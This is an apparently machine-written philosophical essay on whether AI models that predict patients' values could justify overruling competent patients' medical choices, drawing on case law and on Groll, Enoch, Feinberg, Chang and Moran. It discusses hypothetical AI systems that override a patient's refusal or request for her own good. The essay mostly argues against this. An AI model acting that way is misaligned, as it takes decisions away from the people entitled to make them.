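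Some American states require strong proof before anyone may stop treatment on the basis of a patient's presumed wishes. Nancy Cruzan, a young woman in Missouri, permanently lost consciousness after a car crash in 1983, and her parents asked her doctors to remove her feeding tube. She had once told a housemate that she wouldn't want to live unless she could live at least halfway normally. Missouri's highest court found this evidence too weak. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that a state may require "clear and convincing" evidence of the patient's own wishes. It reasoned that people can later correct a mistaken decision to continue treatment, but not a mistaken decision to withdraw it. Former coworkers then recalled other conversations with her, and a Missouri judge found the evidence sufficient. Doctors removed the tube, and Cruzan died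 that December.

A predictor that is right about 70 percent of the time would probably not meet that standard. Marchegiani's proposed retriever might help more, because it would find and date the patient's own statements, the kind of evidence the coworkers supplied.

In the English case *Re T*, Donaldson held that a guess about what a patient would have chosen may count toward the patient's best interests, but cannot justify overriding a clear refusal made in advance. Doctors may ask what the patient meant the refusal to cover, but they may not conclude that the patient would have reversed it if able, because that "would be simply to deny his right of decision." Sharadin's imaginary hospital, which trusts a statistic over a patient's written refusal, would therefore probably be acting unlawfully in England even if the statistic were more reliable.

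Scholars have so far written more about the ethics of preference predictors than about their legal status. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, reviewed 16 publications in preparation for a later legal study. They found more arguments against predictors than for them. Supporters expected more accurate decisions and less strain on families, while critics worried about bias, privacy, opaque recommendations and a shift of power from relatives to doctors. The count is weak evidence of which side is right, and half of the publications were commentaries.

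Refolo and colleagues also cite a survey in which 78.9 percent of 1,169 people said they would want a predictor used if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 percent were opposed. If a patient put that request in writing, the tool would have a stronger legal basis, because consulting it would follow her own recorded wishes. For the 15.2 percent, even a correct prediction would come from a method they had rejected.

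### Helping people decide

The Mental Capacity Act also forbids treating someone as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed. Many disability advocates want to go further and replace surrogates almost entirely with supported decision-making, in which others explain the options and help the person express a choice, but she makes the choice herself. In 2014 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interpreted Article 12 of the disability convention as prohibiting surrogate decision-making. Advocates point to surrogates who abused their power, and to people who never learned to make decisions because others always made them.

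Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, accepts much of this history but argues that letting a surrogate decide for someone sometimes shows them more respect. She describes Rose, a fifty-year-old woman with a cognitive disability and lymphoma. Rose was terrified of doctors and believed her legs hurt because people shot at her whenever she went out. After many conversations she still refused treatment, her carers accepted her refusal as final, and she died. Barclay doubts Rose understood that she would die without treatment. A surrogate would have had to consider Rose's welfare first, and might still have let her refuse, because months of forced chemotherapy would have been unbearable for her. Barclay thinks excluding Rose's welfare from the decision suggested that her life mattered less.

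The knowledge-based ground can explain why people should help Rose understand her illness, but not why her refusal should be final if that help fails. Advocates who think it should still be final need a different reason. English law doesn't make such a refusal final, because it applies the best-interests standard to a person who can't understand or weigh the decision even with help.

Barclay also criticizes a proposal that a trustee do some or all of the reasoning for a person with profound disabilities, much as an artificial leg replaces a missing one. She compares the trustee to a man, Ken, who tells everyone what his partner wants before she can speak. Ken exposes his partner's private thoughts and acts as if her inner life were simple enough for him to read. A sufficiently accurate value model might avoid the charge of oversimplifying, but it would make the exposure worse. The person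 with profound disabilities also has little or no control over the trustee, and greater accuracy wouldn't change that.

### Whether the law is only a rule of thumb

Perhaps the law does rest on patients' knowledge. Judges may let every capable adult decide because most adults know their own values better than their doctors do, and judges can't measure who knows best in each case. Voting ages work this way too. Some sixteen-year-olds have better political judgment than some adults, but testing everyone would be expensive and open to abuse, so a fixed age does well enough. If consent law has the same basis, an accurate value model would give judges a reason to change the rule.

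*Canterbury* gives this view some support. The court said that doctors should ideally disclose whatever the individual patient would consider significant, but it required only what a reasonable person would consider significant, because a doctor could hardly know each patient's ideas. It also refused to let a lawsuit depend on the patient's testimony that he would have declined the operation, which it thought was little more than a guess colored by his injury. The jury must instead ask what a prudent person in his position would have done. Judges adapt their rules to what people can find out, and a reliable model of a patient's values might lead them to revise both rules.

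But both rules concern how much a doctor must disclose and when he owes damages. Neither lets him operate on a patient who says no. Judges also make no exception to the consent requirement for capable adults whose ignorance is obvious, such as a patient who declines to hear the risks or admits that she has no reason for her choice. We might expect such exceptions if the requirement were a rule of thumb for who has the relevant knowledge.

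A good rule of deference may have to cover even patients who are clearly mistaken, because doctors who could overrule clear mistakes might find them too readily. The D.C. Circuit had the same worry about a narrower exception, which lets doctors withhold information that would seriously harm a patient's health. It warned that, without tight limits, this exception "might devour the disclosure rule itself."

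Donaldson's ban on assuming that a patient would have reversed her refusal is better evidence that the law protects the right to decide itself. He objected that acting on such an assumption would deny the patient that right, which is true even if the assumption is correct. He did not argue that such guesses are unreliable, although in 1992 they were. No judge in these cases had to consider a machine that could identify a patient's values more accurately than she could, so none had to choose between protecting her right to decide for its own sake and protecting it because she knows her values best. But to overrule the singer, a hospital would have to prove that its model was accurate and also persuade a court that her right to refuse had always depended on how accurately she judged her own values.

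## The right to decide, whatever others know

If a patient's refusal of treatment is only a report of her values, it loses its force once someone has a more accurate report. So anyone who thinks she would keep the right to decide even if an AI knew her values better than she did has to explain what else a refusal is.

### Bob and Carl

In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) compares two patients who need a feeding tube. Bob has had a stroke and can't get enough nutrition to survive without the tube. He understands that the procedure carries little risk and would help him a great deal, but he refuses because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Carl also refuses, but he is confused about where he is, believes in conspiracies involving his doctor, and doesn't grasp the risks and benefits. He has never had decision-making capacity, so he has left no earlier instructions.

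Bob's doctor must not operate, though she may try to change his mind. Carl's surrogate has to decide for him. Suppose the surrogate also decides against the tube, because Carl clearly doesn't want it. Neither man then gets the tube, and the explanation is the same for each, that he didn't want it.

Groll argues that the two refusals still work differently. The surrogate is asking what would be good for Carl, and Carl's wish affects the answer. Forcing surgery on him might do more harm than the tube would do good, especially when a treatment needs the patient's continuing cooperation, as dialysis does. Groll also thinks that shaping one's own life may be good in itself, even for someone who lacks capacity. The surrogate weighs all this against Carl's need for food. In this case Carl's wish outweighs everything else, which makes it what Groll calls "substantially decisive."

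Bob's refusal is "structurally decisive," meaning it works like an order from someone entitled to give it. His doctor isn't supposed to weigh it against his good, however much weight she gives it, because the refusal excludes his good from the reasons she may act on. In another version of Groll's case, the doctor counts Bob's refusal as one part of his good, finds that it tips the balance, and tells him she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob gets what he asked for, because he asked for it, but he can still fairly protest, "It was not your decision to make!"

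Orders also differ from statements of fact in that an order can give me a reason to act even if I know that obeying it will do no good, whereas a claim I know to be false gives me no reason to believe it. The knowledge-based ground treats the patient as a witness to her own values, so a better witness can replace her, but if her refusal is an order, a better witness can't cancel it.

### What an AI would do with a refusal

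An AI that always did whatever a perfect value model rated best would treat everyone as Carl. The singer whose true *v* is 0.60 asks for surgery, which is worth 0.36 to her, although radiotherapy is worth 0.40. A crude system would give her radiotherapy. A more sensitive one would also count how much she values making this decision herself, and add, say, 0.05 to whichever treatment she requested. Surgery would then score 0.41, and she would get it. But the system would still have made the decision, because if choosing had mattered a little less to her and added only 0.03, surgery would have scored 0.39 and it would have turned her down.

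A more accurate model would only measure the weight of her wish more precisely. Setting the weight so high that her wish always prevailed would leave her dependent on whoever set it. Developers could instead build a system that checks whether the patient has capacity and whether the decision is hers, and follows her decision if both are true. The system could still use the value model to advise her, and the model's accuracy would then affect the quality of the advice but not who decides.

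Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed 400 German doctors about AI that predicts patients' preferences. One objection was that "irrational decisions are sometimes also legitimate" and that the tool would ignore them. This may be wrong about prediction, since a model can learn to predict irrational choices. The objection applies better to an AI that pursues whatever best serves a patient's considered values. Such an AI, unlike Bob's doctor, has no reason to respect a choice that serves those values badly.

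Even Bob's right to decide has limits. He can refuse surgery, but he can't always demand it, because a doctor may have reasons for declining that have nothing to do with him. On the view Groll describes, Bob can demand only that the doctor not decline purely for his own good. So the singer's hospital could turn her away because it had no surgeon available, but not because its AI put her *v* at 0.62.

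### Why predicted agreement is not agreement

A defender of the AI might reply that the singer would agree to radiotherapy if she thought it through, so following the model respects her will. This reply relies on hypothetical consent, the consent someone would give under other conditions. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) considers two objections to it.

One argument is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it, so consent that someone would have given has no effect. The other is that hypothetical consent adds no justification. If an unconscious patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, her wanting to live seems to justify the transfusion already.

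Enoch thinks the second objection can fail because the doctor often doesn't need to know why the patient would agree. Her reason could be fear of death, love of life, duty to her family or the wish to finish a philosophy paper, and she would agree in each case. To answer the first objection, he asks what purpose actual consent serves. If hypothetical consent can serve the same purpose, it can sometimes replace actual consent.

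One purpose is non-alienation, the fit between a person's life and their deep commitments. Enoch imagines two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds, and the other is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the frightened man, who probably regards his fear as something to overcome. Treating the Christian Scientist is more troubling, because it goes against a commitment central to who she is. Neither patient has said anything, so the difference lies in why they would refuse. A good value model could help doctors here.

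Consent also protects sovereignty, a person's final say. In Enoch's example, his daughter worries about his health and refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. None of his deep commitments involves salt. But if he insists, the decision is his, even if he would have decided differently under other conditions. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty.

So a prediction that the singer would agree is not her agreement, even if it is certain to be right. A woman who knows that her husband would sell his car at a certain price still can't sign the contract for him. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book but would resent your taking it without asking. The most serious case is sex, where no claim about what someone would have agreed to makes it permissible when they have said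 no.

The two purposes can also conflict. Enoch describes a man deeply committed to Christian Science who, facing death, gives in and asks for a blood transfusion. It seems clear to Enoch that doctors should give it to him, perhaps because of sovereignty and perhaps because his reasons to live are so good. An AI that acted only on his deepest commitments would ignore his request and let him die.

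Enoch leaves open whether sovereignty matters in its own right or only because having the final say usually helps people live by their commitments. The answer matters a great deal for AI, because if sovereignty matters only as a means, the singer's final say would no longer matter whenever an accurate model showed that she was about to betray her own commitments. The salt example is some evidence that sovereignty matters in its own right, since the final say seems important there even though no commitment is at stake. That evidence isn't conclusive, because people may need control over small things to live by their larger commitments. Enoch also doesn't treat sovereignty as absolute. He isn't sure it would be wrong to give blood to the man who fears needles, even if the man were awake and refusing.

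Patients can exercise sovereignty in advance by writing an advance directive. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that a directive differs in kind from a prediction, even a highly accurate one. A prediction only informs whoever has to decide. A directive is also evidence of what the patient wants, but by writing it she authorizes others to act for her. The article calls it "performative, not merely evidentiary," a phrase it takes from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. But if a patient sees a prediction while she can still change it, and accepts it, she makes it her own instruction and gives it an authority it didn't have before.

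### Sovereign persons

In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, Feinberg (1983) models a person's right to decide on a nation's right to govern itself. He contrasts sovereignty with home rule, in which a state lets a region govern some of its own affairs and can withdraw that permission. A nation's sovereignty is "primal and underivative," so no superior can take it back. Nobody seriously doubts that Peru has the exclusive right to govern its territory, and a neighbor wouldn't acquire that right by proving it could run Peru better.

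In these terms, if the singer's right to decide rests on her knowledge, she has only home rule. She may decide on her own treatment only as long as she is the best person to do so.

Nations are an awkward model for personal sovereignty, since outsiders may intervene in a nation to stop it from killing its own people. Feinberg replies that this difference strengthens the case for personal sovereignty, because a person's desires, values, organs and limbs have no rights of their own, unlike the people in a nation. An AI that overruled the singer therefore couldn't claim to be protecting her love of music from her panic in the way that outsiders can protect a persecuted minority.

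Feinberg admits that he can't demonstrate any of this. He hopes readers will recognize the idea in their attitudes toward themselves, and he concedes that the boundaries of the personal domain are "entirely obscure and controversial."

### The insult of being overruled

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin describes a wrong that fits the AI closely. In a passage Groll quotes, she says a person may act paternalistically just by stepping in because he "knows better than the agent, or may better implement," what the other person has authority to do. She calls such behavior, in words Cholbi quotes, an "intrusion into and insult to" that person's range of agency.

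Cholbi's view of paternalism suggests how an AI could insult a patient even if it has no opinion of anyone. He thinks the intrusion is the basic wrong and the insult follows from it. He compares paternalism to cruelty, which people can commit without meaning to, and judges an act by the mistrust it shows, whatever the actor feels. A hospital that let software overrule its patients would show mistrust even if nobody on its staff looked down on them.

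Cholbi also holds that some intrusions are worse than others. In his example, a recovered alcoholic wants to keep her adult son from drinking. She could hide an invitation to a bar from him when he has already decided not to drink, exaggerate the dangers of alcohol to influence his decision, or try to keep him from ever learning that drinking has any appeal. Each takes over more of his thinking than the one before, so each needs a stronger justification. By this standard, a hospital AI that never mentioned radiotherapy would wrong the singer more than one that exaggerated its risks, and either would wrong her more than one that quietly rebooked an appointment she was about to miss.

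Groll offers a related test in which two employers ban trans fats from their company cafeterias for their workers' good. Eleanor's workers unanimously oppose the ban, without a very good reason, and she imposes it anyway. Zella's workers petition for the ban, and she adopts it because she agrees that it would be good for them. Neither treats her workers' wishes as an order, but Groll objects only to Eleanor. He suggests that she wrongs her workers by acting on the belief that people capable of sound judgment will fail to use it. An AI that overruled the singer would resemble Eleanor.

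That explanation works best when the paternalist's belief that someone will choose badly is unfounded. Groll admits that such beliefs are often justified. He calls it a hard question why overruling the person would still be wrong, and does not try to answer it.

Cholbi tries to answer it by arguing that people can choose badly, so respecting their choices only when they choose well wouldn't be respecting their power to choose. He draws on the philosopher Ian Carter's idea of "opacity respect," which means refusing to let differences in people's abilities affect how we treat them, provided they all have a certain minimum. Cholbi compares this with a judge who must set aside a coerced confession even though it may be true.

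The minimum matters because it stays the same when a better judge appears. Carl falls below it because of what he can't understand, not because his surrogate understands more. Bob would therefore keep his right to decide even if an AI estimated values better than anyone else.

Part of the insult seems to fade when the AI is better than everybody. Nobody is humiliated to hear that a computer plays better chess, and a hospital that overruled all its patients equally wouldn't be treating any of them as inferior to the others. But being overruled is still an intrusion. Suppose a financial adviser moves a client's savings without permission and makes her a good profit. She can agree that he is the better investor and still object, because the money was hers.

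Her complaint makes sense only because she already had authority over the money. A pilot can't make the same complaint when an air traffic controller tells him to wait, because that decision isn't his. So the insult helps explain why it is wrong to override someone's right to decide, but not why they have that right.

### When welfare might outweigh the right

Some philosophers think the right to decide is too weak to stop a beneficial intervention, or that people don't have it at all. Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, draws on psychology and behavioral economics to argue that people are so often irrational that their choices defeat their own goals. She thinks that in many cases a government would serve those goals better by preventing people from acting on their decisions. A value model would strengthen her argument, because a government would no longer have to guess someone's goals.

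Hanna (2018) goes further in *In our best interest*, arguing that it is permissible to intervene in a person's affairs whenever this serves her best interest without wronging anyone else. He rejects the objections that such intervention is disrespectful or violates her rights. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* argues that Feinberg offers the best available arguments against hard paternalism, which overrides even a knowing and voluntary choice, and that because they fail, no good case against it exists.

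*In Our Best Interest*, Cohen's review of Hanna's book, notes that liberals often complain that people with power over others' choices seldom deserve it and rarely use it correctly. They also say that paternalism is disrespectful even when it works. The complaint about incorrect use would not apply to an AI that never made a mistake, so the case against giving it such power would rest much more on disrespect and rights.

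Bob is the critics' best example. Suppose a perfect value model shows that he would want the tube after a week's reflection, but he will die before the week is over. Hanna's view permits his doctor to insert it. Feinberg's does not, because it treats the right to decide as absolute, according to a review of the essay collection *Paternalism*. Feinberg's answer is hard to accept if Bob's refusal is a mistake he would soon disown.

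A defender of the right can allow exceptions. Cholbi thinks paternalism is always a wrong but that a large enough benefit can outweigh it, depending on how much of the person's own thinking the paternalism displaces. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, likewise thinks others may override the right in exceptional circumstances, though even then they may owe the person an apology. Saving Bob's life might qualify. The singer's case is different, because overruling her gains only 0.04. If a benefit of that size were enough, the right would hardly ever protect anyone who was wrong. And if AI routinely knew people's values better than they did, that would not count as an exceptional circumstance.

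### What the right rests on

If the right to decide doesn't depend on what a person knows, its defenders still have to explain why people have it. Groll notes that some philosophers explain it by the good it does and others reject that explanation, and he takes no side. Those who explain the right by its benefits don't have to check for them in each case, just as a country that sets a voting age doesn't have to test each voter.

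Whether such an explanation still holds with a perfect value model depends on the benefit it cites. If patients should decide because this usually gets them the right treatment, a more accurate AI would undermine the whole practice of letting them decide. If they should decide because people have an interest in living by their own commitments, an AI could often serve that interest too. But if people have an interest in having the final say over their own bodies and lives, any AI that overrules them defeats that interest. That interest may include the value that choosing has for the person who chooses.

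Feinberg avoids this test by deriving the right from nothing else. No discovery about who knows best can then undermine the right, but a reader who doesn't already find it compelling is given little reason to accept it. The most promising position seems to be that the right rests on an interest in having the final say, because that reason doesn't depend on the person being correct. Hanna could accept that people have this interest and weigh it against their others, so defenders of this position would still need to explain why it supports a right and not just another number like the singer's 0.05. Groll's example of Bob suggests one explanation, which is that people don't have the final say if their say counts only when it outweighs everything else.

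### Small matters

A right that covers salt may seem too broad. Sheintul discusses Groll's later proposal that competent adults have a right that nobody else act solely or mainly for their good. This would explain why a man wrongs his friend if he hides his own car keys to keep her from a concert that could damage her hearing, but not if he hides them to save gas. It also seems to imply that giving birthday presents is wrong. When Amy gives her colleague Sam a book he will enjoy, she acts for his good, but nobody thinks she owes him an apology. Groll replies that people who give presents normally believe they have implicit permission.

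Sheintul thinks that reply fails and proposes a different right, a right not to have others take over matters that are legitimately one's own to control. These plausibly include health, education, play, relationships, religion, politics and possessions. On this view, Amy wrongs Sam only if he has told her he doesn't want a book and she gives him one anyway, hoping he will learn to like reading. Sheintul claims only that this right explains the wrong of paternalism better than Groll's does, without insisting that people have it.

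Her version gives sensible results for AI. A system that plays a song it predicts someone will love is like Amy with her present. If the listener turns the music off and the system turns it back on because it predicts she would enjoy it, the system has taken over a decision she had made. The right covers small matters too, but when the stakes are low, a good guess is often enough until the person objects. Enoch accepts that it may be fine to touch a sleeping passenger gently at the last stop, assuming he would want to wake up, but such an assumption would not justify removing someone's larynx.

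### Handing the decision to an AI

The singer can keep her right to decide and still tell her doctor to use whichever treatment the AI selects. Cholbi explains that such consent removes the charge of paternalism, because her own judgment then authorizes the treatment. Similarly, in Feinberg's comparison with nations, a state that grants home rule keeps its ultimate authority. But the singer must actually give permission, because a prediction that she would delegate if asked is again only hypothetical consent.

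Her permission also has to be informed. She should know what standard the AI applies, though she doesn't need to understand the software any more than she needs to understand surgery. If she believes the AI will choose what she would endorse on reflection, but it chooses whatever maximizes survival, she hasn't authorized what it does. She should also know how often it has been right when patients disagreed with it.

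The permission she gives also needs limits. "Choose between surgery and radiotherapy this month" covers one decision about her cancer, while "Manage my health from now on" covers choices she can't foresee, some of which may matter more to her. Permission to choose a cancer treatment doesn't include permission to decide whether doctors should resuscitate her.

Finally, she must be able to take the decision back by saying so, without first proving that the AI is wrong. If the AI predicts that she will lose her nerve the night before treatment, and the hospital ignores her when she does, she no longer has authority over the decision.

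Some people want this kind of constraint. Cholbi mentions psychiatric patients who sign "Ulysses contracts," agreeing in advance that doctors may use force if they later become ill and refuse treatment. These contracts are easiest to defend when the patient has lost capacity by the time she refuses, because her refusal then resembles Carl's and her earlier instruction resembles Bob's. Holding the singer to her instruction is harder to justify if she still has capacity. But Feinberg observes that a sovereign state can give sovereignty away for good, as Britain did when it recognized India's independence, so perhaps the singer could use her right one last time to surrender it.

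The analogy fails because India gained a government of its own, whereas the singer would be giving away control of a body she still has to live in. If she changes her mind while she has capacity, she is in Bob's position, and enforcing her earlier instruction would mean treating a competent person who refuses. She could reasonably agree to pay for a canceled operation, or ask the staff to wait an hour before acting on a sudden change of mind. But she cannot undo the removal of her larynx, so someone should ask her again just before the operation.

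## How choosing helps to form a person's values

The comparisons between the singer and the AI have so far depended on her *v* already existing, whether it is 0.60, 0.70 or something else. But some philosophers think people partly make their values by choosing. If they are right, the singer may not have a complete set of values for a model to represent until she decides, and a hospital that lets an AI decide for her also skips a step in which some of her values would have formed.

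### Making up one's mind

In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, a summary of his book on self-knowledge, Moran (2004) distinguishes two kinds of question that people ask about their own minds. People answer a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering a feeling that is already there. They answer a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making a decision or commitment.

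Someone can ask either kind of question in the same words. When her doctor asks whether she wants the operation, the singer could review her moods and messages and report that she seems to be leaning toward it. Or she could think about survival, singing and her children, and make up her mind. A model may be better than she is at the review, but after hearing its conclusion she still has to make up her own mind.

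Moran uses this distinction to explain why people can usually say what they believe without observing themselves, and why others give their word special weight. A woman who wonders whether she believes it will rain looks at the sky, not at her own behavior. Moran argues that she is entitled to do this as long as her reasons for expecting rain determine what she believes. Her authority comes from making up her mind, which nobody else can do for her, and doesn't require her to see her own mind more clearly than others do.

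In *Listening to algorithms*, the philosopher Casey Doyle (2024) starts from the thought that something is out of place about handing an inquiry into one's own mind to AI. Doyle compares this to the use of algorithms in criminal law. In both cases, people feel entitled to be an exception to a verdict based on a certain kind of evidence. Doyle thinks this feeling can be justified by agentialism, the view that people have authority about their own minds because they are the agents who make them up. On this view, a woman who asks an AI whether she wants to marry her boyfriend is trying to find out something she should be deciding.

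Readers who don't share Doyle's unease may find the argument less persuasive. The authority it defends also has limits. In his *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004), Moran accepts that most attitudes don't come from deliberation, and he calls the ability to settle them by reasoning "partial, fragile, and imperfect." A man with a phobia can't settle by reasoning whether he is afraid. He has to notice the fear and manage it. The singer could reasonably ask a model how frightened she will be on the morning of surgery.

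Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, objects to the popular idea that algorithms will soon know people better than they know themselves. Razinsky describes self-understanding as a continuing effort to make sense of one's own experience, which differs in kind from a profile built from data. But Razinsky accepts that algorithms can outperform people's self-knowledge, so this difference doesn't prevent a model from predicting what the singer would endorse on reflection.

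Even given Moran's distinction, a model that knew the singer's reasons could reach her answer before she does, because she may make up her mind by responding to reasons she already has. Similarly, a child who works out a sum has to do it herself, even though the sum already has an answer. To show that the singer's question has no answer yet, we need a case in which her existing reasons don't settle it.

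### When neither option is better

Ruth Chang (2017) describes such cases in *Hard Choices*. In a hard choice, each option is better in some respects, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Chang thinks that in many hard choices the chooser isn't missing any information and the options can be compared, though people often assume otherwise.

Chang imagines a diner who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. If the two were equal, adding whipped cream that improves the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet. But the diner may agree that the cream improves the pie and still not find it tastier than the sorbet. So the original pie was not better than the sorbet, worse than it or equal to it. The two desserts are on a par, which Chang thinks can happen when options are similar in overall value but very different in kind. She thinks a week of severe pain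 and a year of moderate headache could be on a par too.

The same test works on the singer. Suppose she knows all the facts, has thought for a long time, and finds neither treatment better. If they were exactly equal to her, her *v* would be two thirds, and raising the survival rate for radiotherapy from 40 to 41 percent would make her prefer radiotherapy. Suppose it doesn't, and she remains torn whenever radiotherapy offers a chance of survival between 36 and 42 percent. Dividing those figures by surgery's 60 percent gives a *v* from 0.60 to 0.70. No number in that range describes her better than the others, so an AI that puts her *v* at 0.62 is more precise than her values are.

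Even this range may be too precise for Chang, who doubts that there is always a unit for measuring such values. A more serious objection is that the singer may have an exact *v* but be unable to find it. Chang's argument is most convincing about dessert, because the diner has tasted both and her own judgment more or less determines which is tastier. The singer, however, has never lived without a voice. Chang replies that people can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better, even if they can't know it. The singer's doctor can also look for some evidence by checking whether the singer's range for *v* narrows as she talks to former patients. If it does, she was probably missing information. If it stays just as wide, parity becomes more plausible.

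Chang thinks people facing a hard choice can rationally either commit or drift. To commit is to put oneself behind some feature of an option, which creates a new reason to choose it. If the singer commits to music, she may then have most reason to choose radiotherapy, though she didn't before. To drift is to choose an option without standing behind anything about it, which creates no new reason. The singer would be drifting if she had surgery just because the surgeon had a free slot.

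On this account, the singer's *v* is unfinished until she decides, and a commitment helps to finish it. Her commitment differs from the preferences that experimenters produce by changing a question's wording, because she is knowingly standing up for something she cares about.

If the treatments are on a par, the singer has made no mistake for an AI to correct, but an AI would have trouble detecting the parity. Villiger points out that someone who commits to tennis when it is on a par with soccer will choose tennis again next time, just as if she had always preferred it. Similarly, if an AI estimates the singer's *v* at 0.62 and she then commits to music, the estimate will seem correct and its developers will count it as a success, although her values did not yet determine the choice when the AI made it. Villiger suggests programming AI to flag possible cases of parity, for example when the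 options serve different kinds of value and several explanations fit a person's past choices equally well. Such a system could give the singer a range for *v* and tell her that the rest is up to her.

If the hospital ordered the operation for her, the singer could commit only to what it left her, and she would lose the chance to commit to her voice. She could still throw herself into composing afterward, just as people build their lives around other things they never chose, such as their native language. Chang allows for this, since she thinks a person can commit to a partner who began as a casual fling.

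### Choices that change the chooser

Some choices also change the values by which people later judge them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes two ways an experience can transform someone. As Villiger explains them, in an epistemic transformation a person learns what something is like and could not have learned it otherwise, and in a personal transformation what they care about changes. Becoming a parent can involve both. Someone who loved parties may come to prefer an evening at home with the family, and could not have known beforehand what that would be like.

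Suppose the singer would care less about having a voice if she lost hers, and slightly more if she kept it. The table shows how much each treatment is worth according to the values she would hold at different times.

| When she judges | Her *v* | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| A year after surgery | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| A year after radiotherapy | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

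Whichever treatment the singer has, she will later think it was the better choice. An AI could predict every number in the table, but that wouldn't settle which row should determine the choice, because, as Villiger notes, how much weight to give future preferences is a normative question. The hospital could adopt a rule, such as always going by a patient's present values, but here that would amount to choosing radiotherapy for her. She has a better claim than the hospital to make that choice, because she will become one of these people.

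Villiger also describes Paul's worry that a forecast based on other people's experience reflects their values (the reference-class objection again) and doesn't acquaint the chooser with the person she might become. One proposed remedy is to let her talk to a digital twin that simulates her after the change. Villiger doubts that this would help more than talking to someone who was like her beforehand and has been through the change. For the singer, that would be another singer who has lost her larynx.

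It is unclear how many medical decisions are transformative in this way. Villiger says that major ones often are. But patients who had lived with a colostomy still wanted normal bowel function enough to give up months of life for it. If surgery would hardly change the singer's *v*, the rows of the table would be nearly identical, and Paul's argument about changing values would give little reason to leave the decision to her.

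### Scanlon's three reasons for wanting a choice

Choosing can also matter when it doesn't change a person's values. In his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives three reasons why people want what happens to them to depend on their choices.

The most obvious benefit of choosing is that it tends to get people what they want. A diner usually orders her own meal because she knows what she likes, but if she doesn't know the cuisine, she may do better by letting a friend order.

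Choices also express who people are. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would be better at picking something she likes, because a present he chooses reflects his feelings about her.

Finally, when adults normally decide some matter for themselves, denying that choice to one of them marks that person as inferior.

A better predictor could weaken only the first of these reasons. A program might find a present that Scanlon's wife would like more, but the present would no longer express his thoughts about her. Choosing radiotherapy likewise lets the singer express what music means to her, which she can't do if an AI assigns her the same treatment. Denying her a choice that other patients have would be just as demeaning if the AI were more accurate. Losing the choice might be less demeaning if it became customary for hospitals to let AI decide for everyone.

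These reasons don't apply equally to every decision. Hardly anyone expresses themselves through which antibiotic they take, so a patient loses little by leaving the choice to someone who knows more.

### Mill on practice

In the chapter on individuality in *On Liberty*, Mill adds that choosing develops a person's abilities. He argues that people exercise judgment, and even moral preference, only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, are "improved only by being used." Someone who chooses their own way of life has to observe, think ahead, tell better options from worse and stick to a decision, while someone who lets others choose it needs only the ability to imitate. Mill allows that the second person might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but thinks they would be worth less as a human being.

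An AI that made all of someone's choices would also run short of evidence about what she would choose herself. If it had picked her food, friends and work since she was twenty, by the time she was fifty its records would mostly show its own choices, and she might not know what she would have chosen either.

Mill's claim is about the effects of choosing, so evidence could show that it is wrong. He also gives no reason to refuse advice. Decision aids made patients less likely to leave the choice to the clinician. Answering good questions from an AI might exercise the singer's judgment more than deciding alone in a panic would.

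His argument is weak when applied to the singer's present decision, because she will face it only once and will have few chances to use any skill she gains from it. It is more persuasive about ordinary choices that people make repeatedly, because people learn to choose by making many of them, even though any single one may matter very little.

### Predicting the commitment itself

If the singer is going to commit to music, perhaps an AI could predict that too. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, gives good reason to think a person can accept such a prediction and still have a decision to make. In one of her examples, your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust your friend, so you believe it too. Your friend expects you to come to see the reasons for adopting, but you haven't yet, so you have not decided. More confidence in the prediction wouldn't change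 that, because evidence that you will adopt the child is different from a reason to do so.

Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argue that people can't coherently decide what to do while also predicting what they will do. Alan Hájek disagrees. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, he argues that someone choosing between red and white wine can rationally assign a probability to each choice while still deliberating. The singer has to set the AI's prediction aside while she decides if Levi is right, but she can keep it in mind if Hájek and Hieronymi are right. Her deliberation doesn't prevent the AI from making a prediction in either case.

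There may be a fact about what the singer will commit to before she chooses, so it is too strong to claim that there is nothing to know. But if the treatments are on a par today, a commitment gives her a reason only once she makes it. Suppose the AI correctly predicts on Monday that she would commit to music by Friday. If the hospital starts radiotherapy on Monday because of that prediction, it is acting on a reason she doesn't have yet.

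Predictions can also tempt people to stop deciding. If the AI tells the singer that she will choose surgery, she may sign the form as though the matter were closed. Hieronymi follows Jean-Paul Sartre in calling this bad faith, because the singer would be pretending that the prediction had made a decision she was making herself. Planning around a predicted failure is different, and is often wise. The man who has given up drinking hands his sister his bank card every payday because he takes the forecast seriously and wants to keep to his decision.

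### Which decisions this protects

Many choices don't form a person's values. Someone who buys the same bread every week is acting on a taste she already has. A Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood all her life may also be acting on a settled conviction when she refuses it again, and a good model could have identified that conviction beforehand. Her refusal still expresses who she is, and she still has sovereignty. But we can't defend her decision by claiming it created the value behind it.

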